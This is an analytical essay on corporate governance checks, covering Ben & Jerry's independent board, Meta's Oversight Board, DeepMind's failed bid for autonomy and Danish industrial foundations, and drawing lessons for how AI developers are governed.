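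The arrangement lasted about twenty years without a public dispute. In July 2020 the board resolved to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced the decision a year later. According to Legal Newsline, Unilever spent that year fighting the resolution. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the local distributor, which could then keep selling there. The board had the power to block harmful uses of the trademark, but Unilever went ahead without its approval. Ben & Jerry's sued, and the two sides settled later that year.

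Unilever sometimes found the board's independence useful. In February 2024 its chief executive said that Unilever took no position on the war in Gaza, but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024). That November, Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued Unilever, accusing it of censoring those views. Unilever denied the accusation.

The directors believed that the threat of a lawsuit had worked before. In a letter, Ben & Jerry's Independent Board (2025) said that Unilever had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members over a proposed donation to a medical charity for Palestinians. According to the letter, Unilever gave way only when it learned that the directors were ready to go to court and that it would have to defend its refusal in public. The directors wrote the letter during a lawsuit, and it gives only their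 side.

#### How the independent directors lost their seats

By then Unilever was preparing to spin off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum. In October 2025 Magnum's chief legal officer sent the independent directors seven allegations against their chair, Anuradha Mittal, and argued that these made her ineligible to serve. The directors unanimously refused to ask for her removal. Under the merger agreement, their decision should have been final.

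Instead, new rules limited directors to nine years, including years already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that this ended the terms of three directors, including Mittal. By late January, six of the eight board members had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever. The agreement restricted the removal of directors, but the owner could get much the same result by changing who was eligible to serve. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the directors called this a purge and Unilever called it a lawful application of governance rules.

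The departures also ended the agreement's process for replacing independent directors, because only those in office could choose new ones and none remained. The drafters had foreseen this problem for the short period before the merger closed and provided a way to refill the seats, but they did not extend that provision to the permanent board.

Magnum also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. The foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum replied that it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its changes followed the merger agreement.

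#### The August 2026 ruling

On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He agreed that the board had authority over parts of the business, but found that its powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The foundation had no such right either. The dismissed claims included most of the complaints about censorship, so the court did not decide whether Unilever had silenced the company.

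The claims that survived were ones the directors could bring in their own names. They can challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over payments they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). If they win on eligibility, the protection against removal may be stronger than it looked in January. But that ruling would come long after the directors lost their seats, and Magnum has been running the company in the meantime.

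Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement required. The new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental and social justice, economic equity and free speech, according to Mirza (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may turn out to be sincere and stubborn, but they know how their predecessors lost their seats.

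In October, the founders were exploring a plan to move Ben & Jerry's into employee ownership. Magnum would have to agree, and it says the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Cohen said all he could do was try to stir up more public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer*. Although he had negotiated one of the most protective merger agreements of its time, he had roughly the same means of influencing Magnum as any other critic.

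Unlike an AI developer, Ben & Jerry's was a small part of a very large owner and did not need to raise billions from new investors. The pressure on its board came mostly from political controversy. An AI developer's board would face that pressure too, along with pressure from investors who had paid for the next model and wanted it released. The merger agreement therefore faced a fairly easy test as a contractual check, and it still failed to keep the independent directors in place.

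### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, published the charter of its Oversight Board in September 2019. The Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust so that management would not control the members' pay, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back, but it decides whether to add more when the trust runs low.

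Under the charter, Meta must comply with the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations, but may refuse them. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board's members, so Meta cannot take back the Board's binding power on its own.

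In June 2023, for example, the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. Suspending a head of government was much riskier for Meta than removing one video, because the company could have lost access to the country.

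The Board had somewhat more influence over Donald Trump's suspension after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It upheld the suspension but objected that Meta had set no end date. It required Meta to set a proper penalty within six months, but let the company decide what that would be. Meta chose a two-year suspension and restored his accounts in early 2023.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the Board could review in its whole existence, and Meta did not need the Board's consent for any of them. In April the Board criticized the announcement as hasty and asked Meta to examine the effects on human rights. The Board could still overturn individual decisions, but it had to apply the rules Meta had just rewritten.

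Meta has accepted many of the Board's recommendations, such as giving users clearer reasons when it removes a post, and having to answer in public makes a refusal more awkward. But the record suggests Meta gave up control over individual cases because it kept control over the rules. An AI developer could do the same by letting an outside panel rule on single complaints about a chatbot while management decided which models to release.

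Meta did not need investors' permission to create its Oversight Board, because it funds its business largely from advertising revenue and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Meta also loses almost no revenue when the Board restores a post. An AI developer that accepted a binding ruling against its main model might lose months of sales while still owing money for computing power.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

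Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders thought very powerful AI might be dangerous, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. Neither company disclosed the board's members or powers, so outsiders could not tell whether it ever restrained anyone.

The founders then spent years trying to get something stronger. In May 2021 Parmy Olson described their negotiations with Google in the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the talks. The founders had sought more autonomy, including a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control the AI they were trying to build. Google ended the talks that spring, and DeepMind remained a subsidiary. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

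No binding commitment was ever in place, so this case tests only whether a subsidiary can obtain independence after a sale. DeepMind's accounts help explain why it could not. It was asking its parent to give up control while continuing to fund it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived about £1.1 billion of its debt.

The founders' only leverage was that they and their researchers could resign. But resigning would have meant leaving behind Google's computing power and their work there, and few other companies could have paid for research on that scale. Ben & Jerry's got much better terms because it negotiated before the sale, when Unilever still needed the support of the Ben & Jerry's board.

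Of the four cases, DeepMind is the closest to today's AI developers because it needed more money than its own products could earn. The main difference is that Google was its only source of capital. Anthropic and OpenAI can negotiate with several competing investors and suppliers, which may let them get better terms for a check on their own decisions. But they also need far more money than DeepMind did in 2019, and an investor can require them to remove a check as a condition of funding the next round.

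### Industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in an ordinary business. The founder gives it the shares permanently, and it has no owners. Its charter sets its purposes, which are usually to look after the company and to give money to research or charity. In Denmark, changing those purposes requires permission from public authorities.

The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and later left it his brewery. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's directors, so the brewery's managers cannot choose who supervises them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes.

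#### The research on survival and performance

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these companies with various colleagues since the 1990s. Economists might expect them to do badly, because nobody gets rich by making a foundation's managers work harder. The studies have generally found otherwise:

| Study | Companies compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Thomsen (1996) | Foundation-owned, family-owned and widely held companies among the 300 largest in Denmark, 1982–1992 | The foundation-owned companies performed about as well as the others |
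| Thomsen and Rose (2004) | Foundation-owned and other companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange | The foundation-owned companies did no worse |
| Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018) | Foundation-owned and other Danish companies | The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced managers less often |
| Hansmann and Thomsen | 113 foundation-owned Danish companies, 2003–2008 | Companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from their own management |

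Advocates of foundation ownership often cite this research's finding that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Much of that difference could come from which companies become foundation-owned. Founders usually give their shares to a foundation late in life, when the business is already established, so companies that fail early seldom reach that point.

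An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 250 still exist after 20 years, and 100 after 40. Suppose also that in year 20, foundations take over 20 of the 250 survivors and have no effect on them. Those 20 would have the same 40% chance as the other survivors of lasting another 20 years, so about eight would still exist in year 40.

| Group | Companies at the start | Alive after 40 years | Survival rate |
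|---|---|---|---|
| Later owned by a foundation | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Never owned by a foundation | 980 | 92 | About 9% |

Foundation ownership would seem to have quadrupled a company's chances even though it had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry from the date of the transfer. They cannot easily correct for the founder's character, since someone willing to give away a fortune to keep a company independent has probably also run it cautiously. The performance results are better evidence that foundation ownership does not ruin a company than that it improves one.

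Hansmann and Thomsen compare foundation-owned companies only with one another, so their result avoids this problem. But the company's success may come first, since it may help pay for a more professional and separate board. The result still fits the worry about the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

#### When the foundations used their power

A controlling foundation can change a company's leadership quickly. In October 2025, after the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with Novo Nordisk's board about how fast to replace directors, the board's chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company's board the next month. The foundation had enough votes to act without the support of staff or other investors.

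However, the foundation acted when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs, and it wanted the company to recover faster. Its intervention is evidence that foundations can control a company, but not that they will make it give up profit to protect the public. Their charters seldom force that choice, since a profitable drug company or brewery also pays for the foundation's research grants.

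Carlsberg's history is more useful for an AI developer because the company needed a lot of money. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter had long required it to own a majority of the brewery's shares, which limited how many new shares the company could sell. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule to require only a quarter of the share capital, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg then raised about 30 billion Danish kroner from shareholders in 2008 to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

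The foundation gave up the part of the rule that blocked the purchase and kept the part that preserved its control. This was probably a reasonable bargain, but it suggests that a foundation will loosen even a very old rule when its company wants enough capital. Carlsberg needed that much capital once, for a business with steady profits. An AI developer may need it every year, before it has shown that it can make steady profits, so its investors would have many more chances to ask for voting control as well.

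### Enforceable rights and independent money

The cases differ in whether anyone outside management could enforce the check and whether that person or body had its own money:

| Case | Who could enforce the check | Source of money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Individual directors, on appointments and removals | The owner | Lasted about 20 years before a serious public conflict; the owner replaced the independent directors after 25 |
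| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees and Board members can refuse changes to the charter | A trust that Meta has to refill | Binding on single posts, but not on policy |
| DeepMind | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Google | Never gained legal independence |
| Danish foundations | The foundation, through its votes; public authorities protect its charter | Dividends and the foundation's other assets | Carlsberg's has lasted for more than a century |

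The check lasted longest where its holder had both enforceable rights and its own money, and never came into being where there was neither. But four well-known cases cannot establish a rule, and the Danish foundations differ from the others in a more basic way, because they own controlling votes in their companies and so do not have to restrain an owner who wants to get rid of them. Rights and money also tend to come together, so it is hard to say which matters more. The Ben & Jerry's ruling suggests that rights matter separately, because the only claims that survived were those the directors themselves could bring.

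Anthropic's Trust has strong rights over the board but no wealth of its own. The OpenAI Foundation, like a Danish foundation, has both strong rights over the board and its own wealth, but nearly all of that wealth is in OpenAI shares.
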